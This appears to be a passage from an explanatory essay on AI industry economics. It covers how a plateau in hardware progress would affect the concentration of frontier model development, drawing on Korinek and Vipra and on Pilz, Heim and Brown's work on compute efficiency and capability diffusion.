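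Korinek and Vipra's own figures imply a smaller effect. In their 2024 revision, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and spending on it grows 3.09-fold, so cheaper computing contributes a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, three of the six developers would remain after two years. Korinek and Vipra also doubt that training costs must outgrow the market, because more capable models bring in more revenue.

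In 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as well ahead of its competitors. By the second version of their paper a year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk that one developer would pull far ahead by using its best models to build the next ones faster. But anyone with enough money could clearly enter the market, and rapid hardware progress helped keep the cost of entry down.

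The leaders might also respond to a plateau by holding their budgets steady. Their training compute would then stop growing, which would give followers time to catch up. A developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year would match the leader in a little over three years. So a plateau concentrates frontier development if the leaders can afford to keep scaling up, and opens it up if they can't.

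### Cheaper computing helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper computing helps leading developers as well as small ones. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of training a model to a given level (the access effect) and lets every developer train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The leaders therefore discover new abilities first, even as their older ones spread to other developers. Their larger budgets, unpublished methods and in-house chips widen the gap further.

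A hardware plateau would weaken both effects without ending either, because better methods also make training cheaper. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year and hardware by 49%, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $0.7 million three years later. With no hardware progress, it would cost about $2.3 million, and reaching $0.7 million would take almost another year. The delay would be longer if methods also improved more slowly because developers had less compute.

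Pilz and colleagues also discuss performance ceilings, beyond which improving a model no longer makes it more useful. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. At a ceiling, followers can catch up as training gets cheaper. In a hardware plateau, by contrast, better models are still useful, so leaders have a reason to keep spending, and followers get less help from falling costs.

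If a plateau made better methods the main source of cheaper training, secrecy would protect the leading AI developers more than it does now. Anyone who can afford a better chip can buy one, but better methods spread only when their inventors publish them, staff change jobs or rivals work them out. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

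So far it hasn't protected them much. In August 2026 Tunguz calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 averaged 96% of the score of the most expensive models on an intelligence index, at about 40% of the cost. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American chips. But a difference of a few points on such an index can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, for which customers pay the highest prices.
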